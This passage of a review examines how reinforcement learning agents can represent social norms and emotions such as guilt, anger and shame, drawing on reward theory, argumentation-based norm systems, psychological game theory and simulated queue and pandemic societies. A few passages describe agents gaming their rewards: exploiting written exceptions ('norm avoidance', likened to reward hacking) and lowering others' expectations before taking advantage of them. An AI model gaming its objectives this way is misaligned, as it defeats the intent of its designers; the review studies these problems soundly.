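
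They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A reward that teaches an agent to queue properly in a shop may therefore fail at a bus stop, even if another reward would work there.

Some counterexamples matter less because they involve two policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. No reward can rank one of these policies above the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from preferences over what happens rather than over policies, so the two rank equally. A designer can usually ignore situations that never arise, although people sometimes judge others by what they would have done.

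### Duties that arise from a breach

Some norms take effect only when somebody breaks another one. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. An example is "Do not jump the queue; if you do, apologise."

Suppose that jumping the queue gives the agent 3 more reward than waiting. The designer subtracts 1 if the agent jumps and apologises, and 4 if it jumps without apologising. The designer could instead subtract 4 and 5.

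| What the agent does | Penalties of 1 and 4 | Penalties of 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 0 |
| Jumps and apologises | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Jumps without apologising | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

With the lower penalties, the agent jumps and apologises every time. It fulfils the duty to apologise but breaks the ban on jumping, because jumping brings a reward of 3 and a penalty of only 1.

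The higher penalties put all three options in the right order, so a reward function can express this norm. But as with guilt, the penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by breaking the norm. An agent that would gain 10 by jumping would still jump if the penalty were 4.

Rewarding the apology is risky too. If jumping gains the agent 3 and carries a penalty of 4, jumping alone yields −1, which deters the agent. But if apologising afterwards adds 2, the total is 1, so the agent jumps to get the reward for apologising.

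When the apology comes at a later step, the state also has to record that the agent has jumped the queue and not yet apologised. If the penalty for jumping works, the agent rarely jumps and has few chances to learn to apologise. An agent that keeps exploring will sometimes jump and can learn that apologising afterwards is better, but one that has never jumped won't have learned what to do if the crowd pushes it to the front.

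Even when the order is correct, the totals don't show whether someone broke a norm. People generally think that somebody who jumps the queue and apologises has still done something wrong, but in the table this appears only as a total of −1, which a long wait could also produce.

### History, exceptions and strict priority

The only reason a Markov reward can't express the turn-taking norm is that the afternoon state doesn't record what happened in the morning. If it did, the designer could reward the agent for doing the opposite in the afternoon. A reward machine has the same effect because it is a small program that tracks the relevant events and adjusts the reward to match. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express the turn-taking ordering. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what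 happens over time, can too.

Memory makes learning harder, however, because each yes-or-no event the agent records doubles the number of states. Recording ten events multiplies it by 1,024. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for excluding history-dependent rewards from their analysis. A designer who knows that only the last turn matters can store just that, but knowing this requires having already worked out much of the norm.

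A richer state can handle exceptions as well. If the rule is "Do not jump the queue unless somebody waves you through", the state has to show whether somebody has waved, and the penalty drops to zero if they have. Exceptions are hard because there are so many of them. The person in front may have fallen asleep, or the customer pushing past may need an ambulance. An agent can make an exception only if its state includes the relevant fact, so the designer has to think of that fact beforehand.

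Memory doesn't help with strict priority. One example is the norm "Never put anybody at greater risk of injury to save time, however much time you save." If the penalty for an injury is 1,000 and the reward for getting food early is 1, a shortcut that raises the risk of injury by 1 in 10,000 adds an expected penalty of only 0.1, so the agent takes it. Raising the penalty to 1,000,000 rules out that shortcut, but a shortcut that raises the risk by 1 in 10 million again adds an expected penalty of only 0.1, so the agent takes that one.

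Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when a designer wants to combine several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the intended ranking of policies only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the rewards. Giving one reward strict priority over another doesn't meet this condition, except in trivial cases, such as when the two rewards always agree. Neither does setting a limit on violations, such as "Get as much food as you can, provided that violations stay below this level." They also prove that Markov rewards usually can't express norms about what the agent could do, such as a requirement that it should always be able to return to where it started.

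Skalse and Abate point out that, despite these results, a Markov reward can make any one fixed policy optimal if the policy makes no random choices. In a small environment, a heavy enough penalty will produce the same best policy as strict priority, because the risks can't be arbitrarily small. But the reward can't also rank all the other policies correctly. This matters because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to steer it towards the better of the imperfect ones.

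Separate rewards make strict priority possible. The agent compares its actions by expected injuries and considers food only to break ties. Learned estimates almost never tie exactly, though, so food would hardly ever count. A designer can treat nearly equal estimates as ties, but then the agent may accept slightly more expected injury to get food.

Separate rewards can also replace memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In the turn-taking example, one reward could count the visits on which the agent goes first, and another the visits on which it gives way. Requiring at least one visit of each kind leaves exactly the two acceptable policies.

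### Agents with explicit rules

A designer can write norms as rules and have a program work out the consequences, instead of choosing penalties by hand. In the simplest version, the program turns the rules into reward. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), a robot learns from reward that an automatic system issues according to norms describing how a human institution works. The method doesn't depend on a particular learning algorithm, and the experiments applied the same norms in different domains. A norm such as "Customers wait their turn" could cover both a bakery and a pharmacy, once someone had specified who counts as a customer in each.

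Reusing rules saves work and addresses the problem of moving between environments. But the agent still receives the norm as a number in its reward, so it can still learn to break the norm when other rewards outweigh the penalty.

A second approach keeps the norms apart from the task reward. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a design of this kind by Neufeld, called norm-guided reinforcement learning. In the queue, it would work roughly as follows:

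1. The environment attaches labels to each state, such as "ahead of somebody who arrived earlier".
2. Rules about what counts as what turn the labels into facts that the norms refer to. Being ahead of somebody who arrived earlier counts as having jumped the queue.
3. A program checks these facts against the norms and reports any violation.
4. The agent updates its policy and gives compliance priority over the task reward.

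Giving compliance strict priority resolves the apology example. Waiting involves no violations, jumping and apologising involves one, and jumping without apologising involves two. The agent therefore waits whether jumping would gain it 3 or 300. If it ends up at the front anyway, it apologises, because this avoids a second violation.

It would also wait until it starved, unless somebody had written an exception for emergencies. Sometimes every available action breaks some rule, and a design that blocks forbidden actions then leaves the agent unable to act. Alcaraz describes purely rule-based methods as weak in such dilemmas and in environments where the consequences of an action are uncertain.

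Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, focuses on exceptions. Its name combines π, the symbol for a policy, with Pinocchio, the puppet whose companion Jiminy Cricket tells him right from wrong. In this system, Pinocchio is a reinforcement learning agent, and the cricket is a set of software advisers that represent different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police.

For each situation, the advisers give arguments for and against applying a norm. The system represents these as a graph in which some arguments attack others. For example, a medical emergency might defeat a norm against speeding, but the discovery that the patient has already recovered might defeat that exception, so that the norm applies again. If the norm still applies after all the arguments are considered and the agent has broken it, the agent receives the violation as a learning signal. Because the arguments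 are explicit, people can also inspect why the norm did or didn't apply, which they can't do with a learned penalty.

Alcaraz tested this system in four versions of a simulated taxi environment and tracked reward and violations during training. The thesis leaves formal guarantees and more complex environments for future work, so the tests don't show that the system would work in real traffic.

The main drawback is that somebody has to write the norms. Alcaraz acknowledges that people often have to do this by hand, and that finding all the reasons that suspend or restore a norm can be even harder. The thesis therefore adds an algorithm that extracts these reasons from data, and Alcaraz compared it with a standard classifier on several datasets. The algorithm reduces the writing, but somebody still has to supply suitable data. Other researchers have agents infer rules from behaviour by Bayesian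 rule induction, or do without explicit rules, as in the pattern-completion theory of norms.

An agent can also exploit written exceptions. If people who feel faint may go to the front, an agent that can make itself feel faint may learn to do so. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer didn't intend. The agent hasn't broken any rule, so counting violations won't reveal the problem. Alcaraz tried several countermeasures in settings that varied in whether the agent or something outside it suspended the norm, and in whether the agent could reach its goal while fully complying.

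### Internalisation as a new goal

In all of these systems, the agent follows the norm because of a signal from outside its own goals, or because its designer has ranked compliance first. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, propose that internalisation creates a new goal, so that a person who once followed a norm only to avoid sanctions comes to want to follow it because it is a norm.

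Their agent internalises a norm once the norm's salience passes a threshold and the agent has made a certain number of cost-benefit calculations about complying. Salience is how active and important the norm seems to be in the group. After internalising the norm, the agent complies without calculating. It continues to monitor salience, and if the norm seems to be dying out, it starts calculating again.

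Salience rises when the agent sees others cooperate, receives a message about the norm, or sees somebody punish a defector and explain why. It falls when defectors go unpunished. The weights are set by hand. Seeing a punishment with an explanation has a weight of 0.99, compared with 0.33 for seeing one without.

Tests of the design used populations of 100 agents that met in pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. After each game, an agent could give up 1 unit of payoff to take 4 from a defector. Ten agents were educators, who held the norm of cooperation from the start and sent messages about it. The rest were a mix of internalisers and Q-learners, and the Q-learners had no concept of a norm. Until they internalised the norm, the internalisers cooperated only if they put the chance of punishment above 30%.

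In one experiment, punishment became impossible after step 600, roughly when the internalisers had internalised the norm. Cooperation remained stable in populations with many internalisers. In populations with few, the Q-learners began to defect, salience fell, and the internalisers went back to calculating sooner. The results are averages over 25 runs.

This is better evidence of internalisation than good behaviour produced by a built-in guilt penalty. The agents' compliance at first depends on punishment but later continues without it, partly because of other agents' reactions. But the internalisers already hold the norm when the simulation starts, so they don't have to discover it. They also have many mechanisms that the Q-learners lack, so the comparison is a poor test of what reward learning could achieve with the same information.

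The program is also simpler than the theory. Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish acting from a sense of duty from acting out of habit, but an agent that stops calculating and complies automatically seems closer to acting out of habit. If salience were part of the state, a reward function could imitate the switch to automatic compliance by adding a bonus for cooperation once salience passed the threshold. The model's main contribution is to explain where such a bonus might come from. That explanation leaves out emotions, which Andrighetto and colleagues think play a significant role in internalisation.

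## Computational models: what in a learning agent could count as an emotion

A learning agent computes several numbers that could count as an emotion: its latest reward, its estimate of how good a situation is, the error in that estimate, or an average of recent errors. Researchers have tried most of these. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, which covers 52 papers up to 2017, sorts the models by what triggers the emotion and what the emotion does. The emotion can add to the reward, become part of the state, adjust a setting such as the learning rate, or influence the choice of action. In some models it does none of these, and the agent only displays it to human observers.

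Teams also use the same emotion label for very different things. "Anger" has meant slow progress, falling reward, being hungry and homesick but full of energy, and cooperating while others defect. The survey found no team that had rerun another's test scenario, so there is little basis for saying which is the best model of anger.

### Emotions as errors in prediction

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, argues that all emotions are manifestations of the temporal-difference error, which most learning agents already compute. This error is the term in brackets in the Q-learning rule. A positive error means that things went better than expected. Broekens calls this joy, and calls a negative error distress.

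In the queue example, the first error for pushing in was −1.1. On this theory that error is the agent's distress, and the 1-point guilt penalty is only one of its causes. As the agent's estimate for pushing in falls, the error shrinks towards zero, even though the agent still loses a point every time. If the penalty were then omitted once, the error would be +1, which the theory counts as joy.

Broekens thinks this fading supports the theory, because people get used to things. Someone who drops from a million to half a million is upset, while someone who rises from nothing to the same amount is delighted, and their errors have opposite signs.

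This fading doesn't fit guilt well. If getting food early brings 4 points, the agent keeps pushing in despite the penalty. Once its estimate has settled, the errors disappear, and it keeps offending without distress. Some human offenders may be like this, but others keep feeling bad about a habit they can't break, even though the feeling no longer surprises them.

Hope and fear also require a model of the world, which the agent uses to simulate what might happen. Fear is a negative error about an imagined event, and hope is a positive one. Suppose an agent's place in the queue has a value of 4, and the agent imagines somebody pushing in, which would reduce the value to 1. Ignoring discounting, the imagined error is −3, which is fear. If somebody does push in, the −3 is distress. If the agent has already lowered its estimate and nobody pushes in, the upward correction is relief.

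*Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (Broekens and Baarslag, 2014) proposed an earlier version of the idea, which matched hope and fear with the value of the state itself. Broekens later rejected this because values converge, so an agent that knew a bad place perfectly would be afraid there forever. On the newer definition, fear lasts only while the agent is still learning or outcomes remain uncertain. For example, if one cliff walk in ten ends in a fall with a reward of −10, the correct estimate for a walk is −1, and an imagined fall still produces an error of −9.

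The change of definition matters for the 2014 simulations, in which agents with an optimistic view of risk gambled more and showed less fear. Optimism raises an agent's estimates, so if fear is defined as a low estimate, optimistic agents will almost automatically show less of it.

Broekens also describes simulations that use the newer definition, in which agents walked along a slippery cliff. Fear was greater when the cliff was closer and when the agent simulated more possible futures, and smaller when the agent assumed more control over its steps. These patterns agree with general findings in psychology, but Broekens leaves the comparison with measured human emotions for future work.

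The theory explains guilt through anger. By showing anger, a person tells an offender that the offender has made things worse for them. Guilt is the offender's own error signal as it becomes less inclined to repeat the act, and by showing guilt the offender tells the other person that it has understood. This requires the agent to work out who caused what, which the standard framework does not cover, so Broekens has a formula for distress but none for guilt.

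### Mood as an average of surprises

Moods last longer than emotions and need not be about anything in particular. One way to compute a mood is as a running average of prediction errors:

m ← m + η(δ − m)

Here m is the mood, δ is the latest error, and η sets how quickly old errors fade. With η = 0.2, five errors of +1 in a row lift the mood from 0 to 0.67, and five steps with zero error then lower it to 0.22.

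Such an average is useful when rewards from different sources rise and fall together. If several fruit trees have turned out better than expected, spring has probably come, and an agent in a good mood could raise its estimates for trees it hasn't visited. Some systems in the survey use a related quantity, the ratio of short-term to long-term average reward, to set how much the agent explores.

Broekens leaves mood out of the theory but tentatively suggests that it is the value of the agent's current situation. This suggestion and the running average give different results for an agent that has lived comfortably for a long time. The value of its situation is high but nothing surprises it, so its mood is good on Broekens's suggestion and neutral on the running average. Neither number could represent guilt, because neither records which act lowered it.

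### Appraisals as a source of reward

Appraisal theory has inspired a different design, in which the agent scores each situation on several dimensions and receives a weighted sum of the scores as extra reward. The survey gives formulas for two of them:

relevance = 1 / (1 + distance to the goal)

recency = 1 − 1 / (steps since the last visit)

A state one step from the goal that the agent last visited two steps ago scores 0.5 on both measures. A state three steps from the goal that the agent last visited ten steps ago scores 0.25 on relevance and 0.9 on the other measure. With equal weights, the second state brings more reward (1.15 against 1.0). If relevance counts double, the first does (1.5 against 1.4).

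Agents with rewards of this kind have often learned faster than ordinary ones. According to the survey, however, the comparison was uneven in two of the systems because only the emotional agents had an estimate of the distance to the goal. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from appraisal and how much from the extra information.

The designers of these systems had taken their dimensions from psychology. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked whether a search that didn't use psychology would produce similar ones. They built an initial population of reward functions from quantities such as the number of visits to a state, the value of an action and the distance to a likely goal. Agents with limited perception learned from these functions in small grid worlds, and each function's fitness was the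 number of prey its agent caught. In each generation the program kept the fittest functions and altered the others by mutation and recombination.

The search produced five useful signals:

- the task reward that an action is likely to bring
- the long-term value of the action
- how the action compares with the best one available
- how predictable its result is
- how new the state is to the agent

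Sequeira and colleagues then tested weighted sums of these signals in much larger environments based on Pac-Man, and the sums again guided learning better than the task reward alone.

The Pac-Man result is good evidence that the signals weren't specific to the worlds in which they evolved. The evidence linking them to emotion is weaker, because Sequeira and colleagues matched the signals to the dimensions of appraisal theory themselves, after the search. The signals also rely on information that most reinforcement learning algorithms already use, so an engineer with no interest in emotion might have found the same ones.

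The signals also fall short for norms, because all five describe an agent's own dealings with its environment and none reflects what another agent wanted or approved of. Fitness was the agent's own catch, so the search was unlikely to find a signal that reflected other agents' wishes or approval.

### Guilt as letting somebody down

Economists have a formula for guilt that does involve other people. It comes from psychological game theory, in which a player's payoff can depend on beliefs as well as on what happens. Battigalli and Dufwenberg proposed it in 2007, and Chang and Smith, in *Social Emotions and Psychological Games*, explain it for psychologists. A person feels guilty to the extent that their action leaves somebody with less than that person expected:

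guilt = max(what the other expected − what the other got, 0)

utility = own payoff − θ × guilt

The number θ is the person's sensitivity to guilt. People cannot directly observe what someone else expected, so they have to rely on their beliefs about it.

In a trust game, for example, an investor can keep 1 unit, in which case a second player, the trustee, also gets 1. Or the investor can hand the money over, which creates a pot of 4. The trustee then either shares the pot, so that both get 2, or keeps it all. Suppose the trustee has θ = 1.5 and has to guess how likely the investor thought the trustee was to share.

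| Chance of sharing that the investor expected | Investor's expected payoff | Guilt from keeping | Utility of keeping | Utility of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4 − 1.5 × 1.8 = 1.3 | 2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4 − 1.5 × 1.2 = 2.2 | 2 |

The trustee shares in the first case and keeps the money in the second. The pot, the actions and the payoffs in money are the same in both, and only the trustee's belief differs. No fixed penalty for keeping the money could produce this pattern, because a penalty above 2 would make the trustee share both times and one below 2 would make it keep the money both times. So a penalty attached to an act, like the one for pushing into the queue, can't be guilt in this sense.

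Reinforcement learning can still accommodate this kind of guilt. If the state includes the agent's estimate of what the other person expected, the reward can depend on that estimate as it can on anything else in the state. Forming the estimate is the hard part, because the agent has to model other people's beliefs.

An investor who cares only about money hands it over only if the expected payoff is above 1, so handing it over implies that they expect the trustee to share more than half the time. A trustee who realises this, and whose θ is above 2, will always share.

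Belief-based guilt also depends on what other people do, so it can sustain a norm that most people already follow but can't easily start one. With θ = 1.5, the trustee shares if it thinks the investor expected sharing more than two-thirds of the time. If 90% of trustees share and investors know it, a newcomer with this θ will share too. If only 60% do, the newcomer keeps the money, which lowers expectations further.

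This formula can also assign guilt incorrectly. Somebody who has learned to expect bad treatment isn't disappointed by more of it, so the formula assigns no guilt to a person who mistreats them. It can also assign guilt to people who have done nothing wrong, if somebody had outrageous expectations of them. And a learning agent with this reward would have an incentive to lower others' expectations before taking advantage of them, for example by building a bad reputation.

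Chang and Smith cite experiments in which trustees returned more money when they believed the investor expected more. That fits the formula, but causation may also run the other way, because people who intend to be generous may assume others expect it of them.

### What happens when nobody is watching

A simple way to tell guilt from fear of punishment is to make selfish choices undetectable. In the trust game, suppose the pot sometimes disappears by accident, so an investor who gets nothing can't tell whether the trustee kept the money. A trustee who shared only for fear of a fine will now keep it, while one who shared out of guilt, on the formula above, will go on sharing because the investor would lose just as much if the trustee kept the money.

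Battigalli and Dufwenberg call the formula above "simple guilt", but they also have a second model, "guilt from blame", in which a person feels guilty only if they believe the other person holds them responsible. In this model, an accident that hides the trustee's choice removes the blame and so reduces the guilt. A trustee with guilt from blame may therefore behave just like one who fears a fine.

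A fixed internal penalty can cause the opposite confusion because it also works in private. It doesn't depend on the investor's beliefs, however, so a second test is to change what the investor expects. In the table, each motive is assumed to be strong enough to make the trustee share when the investor is watching and expects a lot.

| Why the trustee shares | Nobody can find out | The investor expected little |
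|---|---|---|
| Fear of a fixed fine | Keeps the money | Shares |
| Guilt from blame | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |
| Simple guilt | Shares | Keeps the money |
| Fixed internal penalty | Shares | Shares |

Each motive gives a different pair of results, so the two tests together can separate them. The tests work less well if punishers act out of disappointment. Such punishers would punish less when they had expected little, so fear of punishment would look like guilt from blame.

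A learning agent requires two more precautions. It must be able to tell that nobody is watching, since otherwise it has no reason to change its behavior. It must also have time to explore, because its estimates of the value of keeping the money will stay low after the fines stop.

### Anger, shame and the limits of a single number

According to appraisal theorists, anger requires judging that somebody else is responsible for harm to one's goals, and feeling some power to respond. A reward of −1 includes neither piece of information, so the same reward could correspond to anger or shame.

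Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, use four numbers instead of one, for hope, fear, frustration (something good failed to happen) and relief (something bad failed to happen). The overall pleasantness of a state is hope minus fear, minus frustration, plus relief. A state with only 0.8 of fear and a state with only 0.8 of frustration both come out at −0.8, but their four separate numbers differ.

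Even four numbers don't distinguish fear from shame. Balkenius and colleagues treat shame as the expectation of social punishment, such as scorn, and pride as the expectation of praise, so shame has the same position in their scheme as fear of a wasp. They accept that the scheme doesn't fully characterise an emotion, and that whether the emotion is social has to be recorded separately. On their account, people can feel shame about something they haven't done if they expect others to blame them for it. This shame should disappear when there is no chance of an audience, but simple guilt should not.

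Economists have a separate formula for anger. Chang and Smith describe a model by Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith in which a player becomes frustrated when the best outcome still available is worse than the outcome they had expected. The more frustrated they are, the more they want the other player to lose:

utility = own payoff − θ × frustration × the other's payoff

Suppose one player can divide 4 units equally but instead demands 3. The second player can accept the remaining 1 or punish the demand, which leaves both with nothing. If the second player expected 2, their frustration is 2 − 1 = 1. Accepting is then worth 1 − 3θ and punishing is worth 0, so the second player punishes if θ is above one-third. A player who expected the demand for 3 isn't frustrated and accepts.

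Both formulas subtract something from a player's payoff. Guilt depends on the other person's disappointment and gives the player a reason not to add to it, whereas anger depends on the player's own disappointment and gives the player a reason to harm the other person. In the simplest version of the anger model, a player can even be angry at people who had nothing to do with the frustration. A second version limits anger to people who acted, and a third to people who meant to cause the low payoff.

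The objection from appraisal theory therefore counts against treating an emotion as only a number, but not against every use of reward. Some systems in the survey add the agent's emotion to its state and learn a separate value for each action in each emotional state. Such an agent could learn to apologise when guilty and complain when angry, even if both emotions reduced its reward by the same amount. It would still need rules for identifying its current emotion, which most designers write by hand.

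### Fixed kinds, function and feeling

Some psychologists object to the emotion labels themselves. Lists of basic emotions range from 2 entries to 18, and psychologists disagree about which emotions belong on them. Psychological constructionists argue that people assemble their emotions from more general states, such as feeling bad or being agitated, using concepts learned from language and culture. On this view, two instances of anger may share no pattern in the face, body or brain, so a designer who wants to build anger into an agent has no fixed pattern to copy.

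A functionalist can reply that an emotion is whatever plays a certain role, and that a researcher can specify the role without assuming that emotions fall into natural kinds. For example, guilt could be a state that arises when an agent believes its own act has let somebody down, and that raises the chance that the agent will make amends even if nobody would find out. Experiments can then test whether an agent has such a state, even if what people call guilt turns out to be a loose collection of things.

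A navigation system that Williams and colleagues built in 2015 comes close to this approach. According to the survey, they trained two internal nodes to be useful to a robot and named them only afterwards. The labels therefore at least summarise something the robot had learned. Progress and control activated the node they called "happy", which made the robot speed up. Pain and novelty activated the node they called "fear", which made it slow down.

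The reply works only if the role is specific enough. "A state that makes an agent less likely to repeat an act" would fit any penalty, including a fine from the shop. The constructionist can also argue that the role varies with the situation, since guilt leads some people to apologise and others to avoid the person they have hurt.

None of this settles whether an agent feels anything. The evidence is indirect even for people. Chang and Smith report that trustees who acted as the guilt formula predicts had more activity in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, brain regions that researchers associate with negative feelings. But these regions are active in about 40% of all brain-imaging studies, so the activity doesn't show that the trustees felt guilty.

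Broekens treats learning from prediction errors as sufficient for a rudimentary form of joy and distress in animals, because their rewards come from the body, through pain, hunger and hormones. Broekens denies that machines which learn this way feel anything, and compares them with a weather simulation, which doesn't produce rain. Some functionalists would object that a body matters only for what it contributes to the process, and that a machine could do the same thing in another way. The tests with hidden choices and changed expectations can't settle this disagreement, because they measure what a state does, which both sides can agree on.

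## Simulated societies with hand-set emotional rewards

Several researchers have given emotional rewards to populations of simulated agents and counted how many obey a norm, go hungry, fall ill or die. They usually write the norm themselves and set the size of each reward by hand. The agents often do well, but it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from the emotions.

### Rewards for letting others eat

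In an early example from 2011, Sequeira and colleagues gave two foraging agents +1 for holding back from food and −1 for eating again if they had been the last to eat. They based this on Dörner's PSI theory, in which people satisfy a need to belong by receiving signals of acceptance from their group and by living up to their own standards. They represented acceptance with a reward that applied only when the other agent was trying to eat, and an internal standard with one that applied regardless.

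However, the program computed both rewards from what the agent itself could observe, such as whether it had eaten last and whether the other agent was trying to eat. The other agent sent no message of acceptance, could not withhold its approval, and did not have to notice the favour.

An agent gained 1 point of fitness for each step it was full and lost 0.15 for each step it was hungry. A meal kept it full for one step, and it became hungry after 30 steps without food. Sequeira and colleagues searched for the weights on the three rewards that gave the two agents the highest total fitness. They then compared these agents with pairs that learned from the fitness reward alone, averaging over 100 runs of 100,000 steps.

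| Scenario | Best weights (fitness, acceptance, own standard) | Total fitness with these weights | Total fitness without social rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One food source | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2,355.8 | −4,029.9 |
| Two food sources | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 | 13,969.9 | 13,629.1 |
| One food source, and one agent wins every contest | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 8,019.2 | 441.7 |

The total is negative because one agent ate while the other starved. An agent that stayed hungry for a whole run would lose 15,000 points, which could outweigh everything the other gained.

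With equal weights, the rewards explain why the agents shared. An agent that ate last gets a third of a point for every step it stands by the food without eating. If it eats again, it gains a third of a point for being full but loses a third for breaking its own standard. Waiting therefore earns more in the short run, even though the agent has no concern for the other's hunger.

When there were two food sources, the social rewards raised total fitness by only 2.5%, and the best weight on the internal standard was zero, because a reluctance to eat twice doesn't help when there is enough food for everyone. The best weight therefore depended on the environment, and the search had to find it separately for each one.

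Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the social rewards had little impact on individual fitness. But they report only the two agents' combined totals, so the results don't show how much the stronger agent gave up in the third scenario.

### A queue with guilt and anger

The later studies by Tzeng and her co-authors use hand-set weights. *Noe* simulates 400 agents and a shop queue with room for 80. An agent's health runs from 0 to 100 and falls by 1 at each step, and the agent dies when its health reaches 0. Food restores health but expires 15 steps after an agent gets it, so agents have to keep returning to the shop.

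At each step, an agent with emotions does the following:

1. It observes its surroundings, including the emotions that others are displaying.
2. It chooses an aim, which is to get food if its health is below 80 and to wander about otherwise.
3. It estimates the result of each available action. If a norm applies, it takes the norm into account and multiplies the estimate by a factor that depends on the emotions around it.
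4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.
5. It feels a positive or negative emotion about its own action, depending on whether it kept the norm.
6. It watches what the others did and displays approval or disapproval.

The multiplier in step 3 represents the idea that people surrounded by hostility overestimate bad outcomes and so tend to comply. The paper does not give its formula. If it multiplied every option's value by the same positive number, their ranking would not change and the crowd's anger would have no effect. It can change a decision only if it scales some options differently from others, for example by magnifying only bad outcomes.

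The study compares a society of these agents with three others. Obedient agents always queue. Anarchic agents push in whenever they can't get food. Sanctioning agents react to each other's behaviour and base their decisions on their past experience of keeping or breaking the norm. The results are averages over 10 runs of 3,000 steps each.

| Society | Share of norm-keeping | Deaths | Average health | Average wait |
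|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Always | 55.3 | 79.27 | 8.95 |
| Anarchic | 0.22 | 81.6 | 79.50 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 0.88 | 169.3 | 86.26 | 2.55 |
| Emotional | 0.99 | 54.0 | 79.00 | 8.95 |

The emotional society settled into queueing after about 100 steps, while the sanctioning society took about 1,500.

The sanctioning society had twice as many deaths as the anarchic one. *Noe* attributes this to some agents learning to queue sooner than others. The slower learners took advantage of them, and patient agents starved in the line. A norm that only some agents had learned was therefore deadlier than no norm. About 42% of the sanctioning society's members had died, which left more food for the survivors and may partly explain their short waits and good health.

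The emotional society had 1.3 fewer deaths than the obedient one, a trivial difference among 400 agents. The published analysis reports an effect size of 0.65 standard deviations and a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the societies were alike. These figures are hard to reconcile. If each run is one data point and both societies vary about equally, an effect of 0.65 with 10 runs each gives a p-value of about 0.16. The analysis also contains a p-value of 8.45, which is impossible because p-values can't exceed 1. The safest reading is that emotional agents did about as well as agents that had no choice but to obey.

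The comparison with the sanctioning society does not isolate the effect of emotions, because the emotional agents also had the advantage of estimating the outcomes of their actions. An agent that can foresee starvation might avoid it without feeling guilt. There is no comparison with a society whose agents look ahead but have no emotions.

The payoffs (+1 for waiting, −1 for pushing in and −500 for dying) also make queueing attractive from the start, because they include no reward for eating early. Unless an agent is in danger of starving, waiting is 2 points better than pushing in. Even a small danger would reverse this. If waiting adds a probability p of death, its expected payoff is 1 − 500p, which is lower than −1 once p exceeds 0.4%. The guilt in this model therefore deters pushing in only when waiting adds very little risk of death.

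*Noe* is weak evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning. Its agents take past experience into account, but they choose actions by estimated utility, and the published procedure includes no method for learning action values from reward. The study shows that agents with built-in guilt obey a rule they already know.

### A pandemic with punishments, warnings and hints

In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) used Q-learning in a simulation of 100 agents that move between their homes, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. Thirty of the agents are infected at the start. Each agent has a goal, such as shopping or hiking. Vaccination halves the chance of catching the disease and of getting worse, and staying at home doubles the chance of recovery.

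The norm is that agents who look ill must stay out of public places. Agents mistake a healthy agent for a sick one 20% of the time. An agent that sees a violation may force the offender to quarantine at home for the next few steps.

An agent's reward has several parts:

- −2 for dying and −1 for being put in quarantine
- +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for missing it
- +0.5 for keeping the norm and −0.5 for breaking it, as its own feeling about what it did
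- +0.5 or −0.5 for the approval or disapproval of others

The penalty for guilt is small compared with the reward for reaching a goal. Suppose Becka has symptoms and wants to go shopping. If she goes to the café, she gains 1 for reaching her goal and loses 0.5 in guilt, for a total of 0.5. If she stays at home, she loses 1 for missing her goal and gains 0.5 for keeping the norm, for a total of −0.5, so guilt alone would not keep her at home. Even if somebody at the café disapproves, going out brings 0, which is still better than −0.5. Quarantine is a much stronger deterrent because it takes away 1 point and then keeps her from her goals for several steps.

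The five societies differ in how agents react to what they see:

- In **Primitive**, nobody reacts, and agents care only about their goals and their health.
- In **Penalty**, the chance of quarantine is 38%.
- In **Tell**, the chance of quarantine is 20%, and there is an 18% chance of an explicit warning about punishment.
- In **Emote**, the chance of quarantine is also 20%, and there is an 18% chance of an expressed emotion. Agents also feel guilt or pleasure about their own behaviour.
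- **Nest** is like Emote, except that agents also treat the expressed emotion as a hint that punishment may follow.

Tzeng and colleagues kept the total chance of a reaction at 38% in every society except Primitive so that the amount of information would be equal. They trained the agents for 100,000 steps and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| | Primitive | Penalty | Tell | Emote | Nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
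| Deaths (%) | 41.01 | 19.75 | 20.78 | 29.10 | 2.08 |
| Healthy (%) | 46.31 | 77.60 | 76.27 | 67.11 | 97.54 |
| Vaccinated (%) | 82.41 | 36.72 | 35.33 | 32.69 | 93.57 |
| Infected agents who stay at home | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Emotions without hints (Emote) did worse than punishment (Penalty), with 29.10% deaths compared with 19.75%. Some of the published captions are more favourable to Emote than the results table, whose figures the main text repeats. According to one caption, Emote is worse than Penalty on five of eight measures and equal to Tell. According to another, it has fewer infections and deaths than the other baselines. In the table, Emote is worse than Penalty on seven of the eight measures, and worse than Tell on six and tied with it on two.

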